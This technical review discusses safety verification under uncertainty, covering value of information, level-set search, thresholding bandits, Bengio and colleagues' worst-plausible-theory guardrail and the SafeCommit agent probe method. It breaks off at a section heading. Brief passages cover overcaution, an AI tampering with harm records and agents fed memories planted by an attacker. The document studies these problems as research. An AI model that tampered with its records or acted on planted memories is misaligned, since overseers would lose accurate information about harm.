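*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn and split a model of a system without randomness. The user states how accurate the model must be in each region. A program groups sampled transitions into cells, and a solver checks the result against the system's equations. If a cell fails, the program splits it and all the cells that lead to it, since the error may have started in an earlier cell. The refinement is therefore local, though it can affect a long chain of cells.

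On one system with two variables, the program needed 171 cells and took about 17 seconds, while an earlier method with a uniform grid needed 400 cells. On another system, it succeeded in 118 seconds with 400 initial cells and 10,000 samples, without refining the mesh. When it started from 300 cells, it failed at first, then refined the mesh to 358 cells and succeeded. The coarser start gave a smaller model in less time, with 69 seconds for the first attempt and 21 for the second.

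Sampling doesn't always produce the most compact mesh. In two tests on a linear system, an older method that refines its cells by solving an optimisation problem created 60 and 491 cells, while the new program created 152 and 1,431. The new program was faster only in the larger case, taking 93 seconds compared with the older method's 148.

### If the smoothness assumption fails

Most of these guarantees assume a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change, called the Lipschitz constant, L. Setting L too high only loosens the bound, but setting it too low can make the bound wrong. Sağlam and colleagues found that raising L from 1 to 1.25 enlarged their sets of possible outcomes with the same data. In the water-level example, the range of 5.0 to 5.3 assumed that L was 1. If L were really 3, the same two samples would allow anything from 4.8 to 5.6.

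Sudden changes are the most dangerous case. If the relief valve freezes shut at 0 °C, samples from 1 °C give almost no information about what happens at −1 °C, and a method that assumes gradual change may treat both temperatures as safe. The mistake is sometimes detectable because two samples imply ranges that don't overlap, but not when all the samples come from one side of the change.

Zhang and Soudjani estimate the constant from data instead of assuming it, then use it to choose the cell size. They illustrate the method on a two-variable switch with two stable states. The estimate is reliable only if outcome probabilities vary smoothly with the starting point, and they don't for a valve that suddenly freezes. The error bounds also omit terms that disappear only as the data set grows, so they don't certify a verdict from a fixed number of samples. Choosing the cells after looking at the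 samples can also undermine the stated confidence, as a later section explains.

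## Choosing the experiment that can change the verdict

When a bound is too high because facts are missing, engineers need an experiment rather than more computation. Many experiments would leave the verdict undecided whatever their results. To avoid running those, engineers can work out beforehand how likely each experiment is to change what the controller does and how much that change would be worth.

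### What information is worth

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in a 1961 book on statistical decisions. In 1966, Ronald Howard explained it by asking how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity.

Let U(a, θ) be the benefit of option a when the unknown quantity is θ, and let y be the result of an experiment. Then:

value of perfect information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

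value of sample information = E[max E[U(a, θ) | y]] − max E[U(a, θ)]

"Max" picks the best option, and E averages over outcomes, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks they are. The last term in both formulas is the benefit of deciding now. The first term is the average benefit of deciding later, after learning θ exactly in one formula and after seeing only y in the other. Neither value can be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the new information. Sample information is never worth more than perfect information.

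Lecture slides from Linköping University give an example of a result that is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. Selling gains 50 if an unknown proportion is at least 30% and loses 200 if it is lower, while not selling gains nothing. If every proportion is equally likely at first, selling loses 25 on average. Finding 4 cases in a sample of 10 raises the chance that the proportion is at least 30% from 70% to 79%, but selling would still lose 2.5 on average, so not selling is still better. Five cases out of 10 would have made selling worthwhile. Averaged over all possible results, the sample is worth about 25, compared with 35 for learning the proportion exactly.

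The expected net gain of sampling is the expected value of sample information minus the cost of the sample. Slides from Linköping University treat this gain as a function of sample size, so we can also use it to choose how much data to collect.

In the tank example, the controller may raise the water level only if that action passes the safety check. If waiting has no value, an experiment's value is the probability that it produces a correct pass, multiplied by the benefit of acting. A survey of downstream demand can't produce a pass, so it has no value, however much uncertainty it removes.

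### Testing the valve or watching for surges

To pass on valve data alone, the engineers must show that the valve sticks in at most 10% of surges, because 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If it stuck more often, the chance of n tests without a failure would be less than 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. So 29 tests without a failure are enough at 95% confidence. The tests must simulate surges, because the valve may behave differently in calm water.

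To pass on surge data alone, they have to show that the surge rate is at most 0.005 / 0.30, or about 0.0167. This takes 179 periods without a surge, each as long as a fill.

| | Valve | Surges |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate that gives a pass | 0.10 | 0.0167 |
| Trials needed, all clean | 29 | 179 |
| Lowest rate in the world model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a clean record at that rate | 56% | 17% |

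In the earlier diagnosis, the action passed when either unknown was set to its best value, so both looked worth investigating. But a real experiment has to show that a rate is low enough from a limited number of trials, without revealing the rate itself. This is much easier for the valve, whose lowest possible rate is a fifth of the limit the engineers have to show it meets. The lowest possible surge rate is three-fifths of its limit, so even in the best case a surge is likely to occur during the trials and spoil the record.

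A safe action can easily fail to pass. In the safe case from earlier, the valve sticks in a tenth of surges, so the chance of 29 clean tests is about 5%.

Dividing the effort between the two unknowns doesn't help here. For example, the action would pass if the valve rate were at most 0.20 and the surge rate at most 0.025. To show this, engineers who split the 5% chance of error equally need 17 clean valve tests and 146 clean periods. Even at the lowest rates, the chance that all of these are clean is about 16%.

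### Which experiment to buy

Suppose raising the water is worth £10,000, each valve test costs £100 and each period of watching costs £20. The engineers think there is a 60% chance that the valve's rate is 0.02 and a 40% chance that it is 0.20. They think the surge rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. They stop an experiment as soon as it can no longer succeed, which lowers the average cost.

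They also consider a longer valve experiment. If they plan 46 tests from the start, they can allow one failure and still show that the failure rate is at most 0.10 at 95% confidence.

| Experiment | Chance of a correct pass | Value | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 valve tests, no failures | 33% | £3,340 | £1,530 | £1,810 |
| 46 valve tests, at most one failure | 46% | £4,590 | £2,920 | £1,670 |
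| 179 periods, no surges | 8% | £830 | £1,170 | −£340 |
| Survey of demand | 0% | £0 | £1,000 | −£1,000 |

The engineers should buy the 29 valve tests. If raising the water were worth less than about £4,600, they should buy no tests and leave the water where it is. If it were worth more than about £11,100, the longer valve experiment would be better than the shorter one, because the higher chance of a pass would justify the extra tests.

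Perfect information about the valve would be worth £6,000, or 60% of the benefit, so the engineers can reject any valve experiment that costs more than this without calculating what it might find. But this upper limit is a poor way to rank real experiments. Perfect information about surges would be worth almost as much, £5,000, yet the surge experiment is worth only £830.

### Sampling near the threshold

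Listing every experiment is practical for two unknowns but not for thousands of possible operating conditions. Level-set estimation automates the choice of experiment. It aims to find where a quantity is above or below a threshold, using as few measurements as possible.

Most versions use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the quantity at every point from the measurements so far. The model gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is usually larger further from the measured points. *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023) uses the following loop to find defects:

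1. Fit the Gaussian process to the measurements.
2. Compute an interval for each point and use it to classify the point as above the threshold, below it or undetermined, as a verifier does with its bounds.
3. Measure the point with the highest "straddle" score and return to step 1.
4. Stop when every point is classified or the budget runs out.

A common form of the straddle score is 1.96 × standard deviation − |prediction − threshold|. Suppose the threshold is 5. In mild weather the predicted harm is 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and in cold weather it is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are −0.08 and 1.46, so the engineers should measure in cold weather. If they went by uncertainty alone, they would measure in mild weather, where even the upper end of the interval, 4.92, is below the threshold.

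*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes both kinds of rule. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process depends on where the engineers measured, not on what they found. So with the uncertainty rule, they can plan a whole batch of measurements in advance, but they can't use the results to direct the search towards the threshold. Both rules also suit quantities that change continuously, unlike the behaviour of a valve that suddenly freezes shut.

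Always measuring the point whose classification is most doubtful has the opposite problem. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that such a rule can get stuck at a point whose true value is almost exactly on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and one point has a prediction of 4.999 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The chance that its value is below 5 is only about 54%, so it remains the most doubtful point even though the engineers already know its value precisely. They would do better to leave it undecided, forbid the action there and measure elsewhere.

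Other versions change the goal or the stopping rule. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) measures where the expected increase in the volume shown to be above the threshold is largest. A safety version would instead seek the largest expected increase in the volume shown to be below it. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) samples the points hardest to classify and adds a test for when to stop.

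*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) classifies every point by its predicted value alone, so it has no undetermined set. This is reasonable for drawing a map, but a safety verifier needs that set. A condition with a predicted harm of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 1 would count as below the threshold, even though it has about a 46% chance of being above it.

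### Reducing the uncertainty step by step

Reliability engineers often need the overall probability that a design fails. If the simulator is slow, they can't estimate a small probability by running it on random inputs. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a failure probability of 0.002. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 50,000 runs, or 35 days if each run takes a minute.

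They developed a method called stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR), which chooses each run by imagining its possible results:

1. Take a candidate point and list possible results there, weighted by how likely the Gaussian process considers them.
2. For each result, update the model and compute the chance of misclassifying each point in the domain as safe or failing. Combine these chances into one measure of uncertainty.
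3. Average that measure over the possible results.
4. Run the simulator at the candidate with the lowest average, then repeat.

This is the calculation for the expected value of sample information, with loss measured in misclassification instead of money. It covers only the next run, because planning the whole sequence would take far too much computation.

Bect and colleagues compared several rules on a standard problem with two inputs and a failure probability of about 0.4%. Each rule began with the same 10 runs, and they repeated the comparison 100 times. The table shows the average number of further runs each rule needed before its estimate stayed within a given error.

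| Rule | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUR, considering 500 candidates | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| SUR, considering 10 candidates | 19.4 | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| Most doubtful point | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| Less uncertainty in a narrow band around the threshold | 16.6 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| Less uncertainty in a wide band around the threshold | 21.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 |

With the wide band, the runs spread over most of the domain, and 17% of the trials hadn't reached the 1% target after 200 runs. Concentrating on the threshold therefore helped a lot. Calculating the effect of each run in advance helped less, saving about five runs at first and almost none by the end. The simple rule of choosing the most doubtful point is a good option when runs take little effort compared with the calculation.

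These errors are relative to the share of failures among 30,000 fixed points, which is an estimate with a standard error of about 9%, so a result within 1% of that share may be more than 1% away from the true probability. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that when failures are very rare, engineers often combine the Gaussian process with methods that deliberately sample more failures.

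Looking one step ahead can also fail when no early test can change the verdict by itself. After 28 clean valve tests, the upper limit on the valve's rate is 0.1015 and the bound on overflow is 0.0051, still just above the threshold. Under a rule that valued each test by its chance of changing the verdict immediately, the first test would have zero value and testing would never start. SUR avoids this because each run can reduce the total uncertainty a little. Engineers can also avoid the problem by valuing the tests as a batch, as in the earlier table.

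### Sorting many noisy cases

A real valve may work in one test and stick in the next, so engineers also have to decide how often to repeat each test. Suppose they have many valves and want to know which ones stick in more than 10% of surges. Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each valve is an "arm" that the engineers can test repeatedly.

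Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, proposed a simple rule. Test every arm once, then always test the arm with the lowest score:

score = √(number of tests) × (|estimated rate − threshold| + ε)

A mistake doesn't count if the rate is within the tolerance ε of the threshold. Suppose ε is 0. One valve has stuck in 2% of 100 tests, which gives a score of 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. Another has stuck in 8% of 25 tests, which gives 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the engineers test the second valve next. If the estimates don't change, the second valve's score reaches 0.8 only after 1,600 tests, 16 times as many as the first valve needed, because its gap from the threshold is a quarter as wide.

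Locatelli and colleagues proved that the chance of making any mistake falls exponentially with T/H, where T is the number of tests and H is the sum of 1/(gap + ε)² over all the arms. They also proved that no rule can do much better, apart from constant factors, even if it knows every gap in advance.

In simulations with 10 arms and 500 tests, only methods given extra information about the problem's difficulty did better than the proposed rule. With a badly chosen setting, those methods did about as poorly as testing arms at random.

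In one of these simulations, the threshold was 0.5 and the tolerance 0.1, so mistakes about the arms with rates of 0.45 and 0.55 didn't count. By the formula for H, those two arms would still take about 61% of the tests. When the goal is a safety verdict, it may be better to stop testing such borderline cases and treat them as unsafe.

The right rule also depends on which mistakes matter. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimises the expected number of misclassified arms instead of the chance of making any mistake. Neither goal treats approving a bad valve as worse than rejecting a good one, so a safety verifier would still need a separate limit on wrong approvals.

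Known relationships between the arms can reduce the number of tests needed. *LinearAPT* (2024) adapts the rule of Locatelli and colleagues to arms whose rates depend linearly on shared features, so testing one arm can also inform the estimates for others. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) looks for the first arm at or above the threshold when the arms are in a known order. For example, if overflow becomes more likely at every higher water level, showing that one level is safe also shows that all lower levels are safe. The engineers then need to test only around the level where the risk crosses the threshold.

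### Exploring a moving system for one task

So far, the engineers could test any condition they liked, but with a moving system they first have to steer it into the state they want to test. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that learning everything about such a system equally well is wasteful.

Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, extended this idea to systems whose behaviour is not linear. They showed that small errors in the model raise the cost of the resulting controller by approximately:

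excess cost ≈ eᵀHe

Here e lists the errors in the model's parameters, and H is a table of weights for how much those errors matter for the task. With two parameters that don't interact, the formula is h₁e₁² + h₂e₂². If h₁ is 100 and h₂ is 0, an error of 0.1 in the first parameter adds 1 to the total, and a small error in the second adds nothing.

Their algorithm estimates the parameters, computes H from those estimates and plans movements that should reduce the weighted error as much as possible. It then collects data and repeats the process with more runs. The early weights may be wrong because they come from a poor model, so the algorithm also explores a little in every direction.

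To illustrate the problem, they used a system that moves along a line and has 12 unknown parameters. Nine of them affect the motion only in places that a good controller avoids, and another matters only near the goal. Random movements almost never reached the goal, and uniform exploration spent too much time on the nine irrelevant parameters. Only the task-directed method found a good controller. In a drone simulation, it reached an excess cost of 10 in fewer than 20 runs, while the other methods needed more than 40.

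This measures average performance, so the weights may not show which error would push a bound across a safety threshold. The calculation by Badings and colleagues described earlier is closer to what a verifier needs, because it predicted how much another sample would lower an upper bound. Steering a system into unfamiliar states can also be dangerous, which a later section covers.

Normal operation may reveal nothing about the part that matters. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies machines with a weakened actuator, such as the motor in a robot's joint, that the current task never uses. The machine behaves exactly as it would without the fault, so watching it for longer doesn't reveal the problem. A fault in a relief valve that never has to open would go unnoticed for the same reason.

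The method makes test movements to find the fault before the machine gets its next task. It ranks possible movements by how much each should reduce the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis, divided by the cost of the test, and chooses the highest. In one comparison, it detected 76% of faults, while the best competing method detected 60% and random tests detected 34%.

### Searching with a prior and deciding without one

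Calculating the value of information requires a prior, the probability assigned to each possibility before the experiment, while a worst-case bound needs only ranges. The 60% chance that the tank's valve is good was a guess, and one could reasonably object that a safety argument shouldn't depend on a guess.

The engineers can answer this by using the prior only to choose the experiment. A valve that sticks in more than 10% of surges has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 tests, whatever they believed beforehand. They may waste money on tests if their prior is too optimistic, or miss a worthwhile experiment if it is too pessimistic, but neither mistake makes the final bound less reliable. Bect and colleagues similarly suggest that a prior can be just a tool for defining a strategy that works well on average.

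Using the worst case to choose the experiment as well would be too cautious. In the worst case, the valve sticks in 30% of surges and almost every test plan fails, so the best choice would always be to run no experiment.

Comparing regrets is a better way to decide without a prior. At the prices above, buying the 29 valve tests loses at most about £950 on average, when the valve's rate is just above 0.10. Skipping them loses about £3,350 on average if the rate is 0.02, so buying them has the smaller maximum regret. The surge experiment loses about £15 on average even at the lowest surge rate in the model, and more at higher rates, so no prior within the model's range would make it worth buying.

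The separation fails if the final result also depends on the prior. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (2023) points out that SUR and similar methods produce a single estimate of the failure probability without a rigorous interval around it. The paper develops a way to compute one, but it still depends on the Gaussian process being a suitable model.

Nguyen and Huynh's method has a similar weakness, because its guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate. After the tests, the method certifies a minimum performance for each possible task, and the machine uses a safe fallback if that minimum is too low. In the comparison above, actual performance was below the certified minimum in 15% of cases. In another test, with faults of a severity missing from the calibration data, this happened in 27% of cases, even though the method chose the fallback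 64% of the time. A verifier would need to check the chosen action with a bound that doesn't rely on the model's probabilities. The bound must also account for how the engineers chose their samples, including any repeated looks at the data, which a later section covers.

Even if the final bound is sound, a search based on averages may neglect rare dangers. In *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks*, Wang (2026) studied how long an agent can rely on its predictions before it has to observe the world again. In a simulation with occasional risky periods, one rule chose when to observe by averaging over the agent's beliefs. Its predictions exceeded the allowed error in up to 36% of the risky periods, compared with 16% for a rule with a certified deadline and the same number of observations. The averaging rule needed about three times as many observations to match the certified rule.

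The averaging rule looked much better over all periods, with an upper limit of 6% compared with 4%, because risky periods were rare. Two rules that gave more weight to bad outcomes had limits of about 17% in the risky periods, almost as good as the certified deadline. Engineers who use a prior to guide the search can therefore reduce this problem by giving more weight to the worst outcomes.

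## Ruling out the theory that blocks an action

So far, the engineers have known how the tank works and lacked only some of the probabilities. With a less familiar system, they may have several complete theories of how it works, each with its own probability of harm. If an action is allowed only when the probability of harm is within the threshold under every plausible theory, a single theory can block it. The engineers then need evidence against that theory, but they don't need to find out which of the others is true.

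### The worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, developed a bound for this situation. They explain it with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

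Some theories are more believable than others, so the verifier gives each one a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps form the plausible set, and the bound is the highest probability of harm under any of them.

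Suppose the engineers have four theories of the tank:

| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Overflow probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

If α is 0.10, the set contains only A and B, and the action passes with a bound of 0.002. If α is 0.05, C joins the set and blocks the action with a bound of 0.012. If α is 0.01, D blocks it too.

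The guarantee requires:

α < δ × P(true theory)

Here P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, and δ is the chance of error that the engineers accept. The true theory then stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and as long as it is in the set, the bound is correct for every action. For example, if P(true theory) is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005. The engineers don't know which theory is true, so they need a lower limit on its prior probability. The true theory must also be on their list, an assumption that a later section examines.

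The proof relies on the fact that data rarely count heavily against the theory that generated them. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true theory's probability to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold, so the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value. That 5% covers all times together, so the engineers can check the bound after every observation.

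If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, a simpler rule is eventually correct. The verifier multiplies each theory's probability by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product, which is C in the table. The result doesn't establish how many observations are needed before the rule becomes correct.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features add 1 to the arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal of earning rewards conflicts with safety.

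A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail forbids every arm. These are the results over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Worst plausible theory, small α | Rejected almost every action, with few explosions and little reward |
| Worst plausible theory, middling α | Performed much like the average over theories |
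| Worst plausible theory, α close to 1 | Rarely rejected an action, with frequent explosions |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, but frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| True theory, known in advance | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds |

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. If each pull has a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%.

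A small α is so restrictive at first because it makes the plausible set large. All 1,024 theories start out equally likely, so the set contains about 1/α of them, which is 10 theories when α is 0.1 and 1,000 when α is 0.001. A set of 1,000 will include theories in which nearly every feature adds to the reward. If all ten features did, an average arm would give a reward of 5 instead of the usual 2.5, and an explosion would be likely.

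But for a 5% chance of error, the guarantee needs α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true chance of an explosion was 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

A guardrail that rejects everything also prevents learning, because the agent gets its evidence by pulling arms. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and point out that a simple theory may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. More data will rule out such a theory only if its predictions about that data differ from those of the correct theory.

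### How evidence removes a theory

Each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by how much more probable it was under one than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the true theory gives observation z the probability p(z) and the blocking theory gives it q(z), the observation adds ln(p(z)/q(z)) to the log-odds against the blocking theory. The average gain is:

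D = sum over all z of p(z) × ln(p(z)/q(z))

D is the relative entropy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the theories make identical predictions and positive otherwise. Moving from even odds to 1 in 1,000 requires a gain of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which takes about 6.9/D independent observations.

| Relative entropy per observation | Observations needed |
|---|---|
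| 0.5 nats | 14 |
| 0.05 nats | 138 |
| 0.005 nats | 1,382 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Suppose the tank's valve sticks in 2% of surges, but the blocking theory puts the figure at 20%. Both theories give a surge a probability of 0.05, so the probability of overflow is 0.001 under the true theory and 0.01 under the blocking theory. A clean valve test adds 0.20 nats of evidence against the blocking theory, and a jam removes 2.30 nats, about as much as 11 clean tests add. The average gain is 0.153 nats per test, so ruling out the blocking theory takes about 45 tests. Watching for surges adds no evidence, because both theories give surges the same probability.

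If the valve did stick in 20% of surges, each test would add an average of 0.298 nats of evidence for the blocking theory. It would take only about 23 tests to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the action is unsafe.

Ruling out the blocking theory takes more tests when its rate is close to the true rate. If the true rate is 9% and the blocking theory's rate is 11%, the overflow probabilities are 0.0045 and 0.0055, on either side of the threshold. Each test provides only about 0.002 nats of evidence against the blocking theory, so ruling it out takes about 3,200 tests.

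By contrast, a stricter α requires few extra observations if the evidence is informative. Making α ten times smaller means lowering the odds by another factor of ten, which takes about 46 more observations at 0.05 nats each. The exploding bandit's guardrail did badly with a small α partly because it was applied before there was any evidence, and there was no safe test to provide some.

Several theories may block the same action. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) describes a rule by the statistician Herman Chernoff for this case. The rule is to take the theory that currently looks most likely and choose the experiment that best separates it from every theory that gives a different answer. For a safety verdict, those are the theories under which the action is unsafe. As the penalty for a wrong answer grows, the rule's expected loss approaches the lowest possible.

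*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Chernoff's limit on how fast any procedure can learn. The limit is the value of a game in which one player chooses the mix of experiments and the other chooses the theory that this mix is worst at ruling out. Suppose each valve test gains 0.5 nats against the faulty-valve theory and nothing against a second blocking theory, while each weather record gains 0.05 nats against the second theory and nothing against the first. The engineers need about 14 valve tests and 138 weather records to rule out both, so about nine-tenths of their observations should be weather records. If they split their effort equally, they would run many valve tests after ruling out the faulty-valve theory.

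### Theories that fit the same data

When D is zero, the odds never change. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example, called a dogmatic prior, for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable theory of its environment. One theory matches ordinary predictions as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but predicts zero reward forever if the agent deviates. Following the policy therefore provides no evidence against this theory. With one choice of settings, the agent assigns the theory a probability of about 91% indefinitely, and won't deviate unless it expects the policy to earn almost nothing.

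A verifier can face the same problem with a theory that any new action leads to disaster, because every record of normal operation fits it. For a given α, only the prior can keep such a theory out of the plausible set. If α is 0.001, the theory's prior probability has to be less than about a thousandth of the true theory's. Raising α would also remove it, but would weaken the guarantee.

Sometimes a different kind of observation can separate the theories. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. They describe two models of the patients that predict exactly the same blood pressures and outcomes under either treatment. The models disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Their equations give these chances of a good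 outcome:

| | Ordinary patients, both models | Second drug, model 1 | Second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A million more records of ordinary patients wouldn't show which treatment is better with the second drug. But a trial that gave patients treatment 0 and the second drug would provide about 0.83 nats of evidence per patient, so about eight patients would be enough to reach 1 in 1,000. Such a trial could harm the people in it, though.

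No experiment helps if the theories differ only about harm that nobody can observe. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay the same. If it fails, the data favour the wrong theory, because the data are recordings. With a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the first failure. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

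The engineers could look for a new observation, such as an inspection that doesn't use the same records. If no such observation is available, they must choose a different action that is safe under both theories or leave the original one blocked.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as one remedy for overcaution, citing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper's idealised agent considers only enough of the most likely theories to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and plans for the worst of them. It sometimes lets a mentor decide, especially when the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero.

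A mentor can help by safely taking an action, which makes any theory that predicted visible harm from it less credible. But the remaining theories come to agree only about the behaviour the agent follows, so one of them may still predict disaster from an action that neither the agent nor the mentor has tried. The mentor must also be safe to begin with, and the general method is too demanding to compute.

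Another option is to stop letting a single theory block an action. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a guardrail that uses the probability of harm averaged over all theories. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. For the four tank theories, the average overflow probability is about 0.0025, so a rule based on the average would allow the action. Using the average is less cautious than using the worst plausible theory. If theory C is true, the real overflow probability is 0.012, more than twice the threshold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data are enough for the average to reflect the relevant hazards.

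### Probing only what blocks the action

If tests can separate the theories, the engineers can stop testing as soon as one action is safe under every remaining theory, even if they haven't identified the true one. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presents a rule for choosing tests with this goal. The rule groups theories under which the same decisions would succeed, then picks tests that should quickly leave only theories that share a successful decision.

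In one experiment, the goal was to recommend a film from a suitable category by asking a simulated user to compare pairs of films. With eight categories, the rule needed an average of 6.7 questions, compared with 10.3 for a rule that looked one step ahead at the value of information. On a robot task that usually took only two or three tests, the two rules did about equally well. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 1,000 equally likely theories, each compatible with at most two decisions, it allows up to about 22 times as many tests as the best possible plan needs. It also assumes that tests have no noise.

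Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, apply a similar idea to AI agents that act on stored memories. Suppose an agent has to delete some temporary files and email a note. Its memory may be out of date, so the folder might now hold shared results, or the email address might be wrong. Each possibility is a "world", which here means a theory about the current situation. SafeCommit sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

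1. List the possible worlds and discard any that contradict firm evidence.
2. Score how badly each remaining world fits the evidence, and keep those with scores up to a cut-off. The cut-off comes from past cases in which the true world is known. For a 5% risk target and 2,000 cases, it is the 1,901st lowest score of a true world.
3. Group the worlds that agree on which of the proposed actions are safe.
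4. If an action is safe in every group, carry it out.
5. Otherwise, choose a harmless check, called a probe. For each probe, estimate how much it would reduce the weight of the worlds blocking an action, and divide by its cost. Run the best probe and return to step 1.
6. If no probe is worth its cost or the budget runs out, wait, ask a person or do nothing.

The grouping can't change the verdict, because the verdict depends only on which actions are safe in each world. With three proposed actions, there are at most eight groups, however many worlds there are. In the file example, the agent might check who owns the folder, but it has no reason to read every file.

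If step 2 keeps the true world at least 95% of the time, at most 5% of decisions can end in an unsafe action. This limit rises if step 1 sometimes omits the true world. The limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that makes many decisions needs to divide its allowed risk among them.

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator with three to six worlds and three actions per episode. The memories were out of date, contradictory, planted by an attacker or based on permissions that had changed. The researchers ran 4,000 test episodes for each of 10 random seeds, with a risk target of 5% and at most two probes per episode.

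| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Do nothing if the top worlds conflict | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Without probes, SafeCommit was about as safe as with them but took no action in more than half of the episodes. Allowing one probe raised the share of completed tasks from 44.7% to 95.1%, and allowing two raised it to 97.4%. Allowing four did not improve results further.

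With one probe each, SafeCommit and the random method completed almost the same share of tasks, but SafeCommit fell back in 2.4% of episodes and roughly halved the share of unsafe actions. Most of its advantage came from the group with contradictory memories, where it cut unsafe actions from 8.2% to 1.2%. In the other three groups, the difference was less than one percentage point. No comparison combined random probes with SafeCommit's rule for acting, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from choosing the right probe.

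In SafeCommit's simulations, tightening the risk target from 10% to 1% cut unsafe actions from 4.8% to 0.6% and raised task completion from 95.2% to 99.4%, while adding only 0.18 probes per episode. In the exploding bandit, by contrast, a stricter setting stopped almost all activity. The main difference is that SafeCommit's probes were harmless and always accurate, so one probe could eliminate a world completely. A noisy probe yields only a limited number of nats each time, so the agent would have to repeat it, as the engineers do with the valve.

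## Collecting data when the experiment is itself risky

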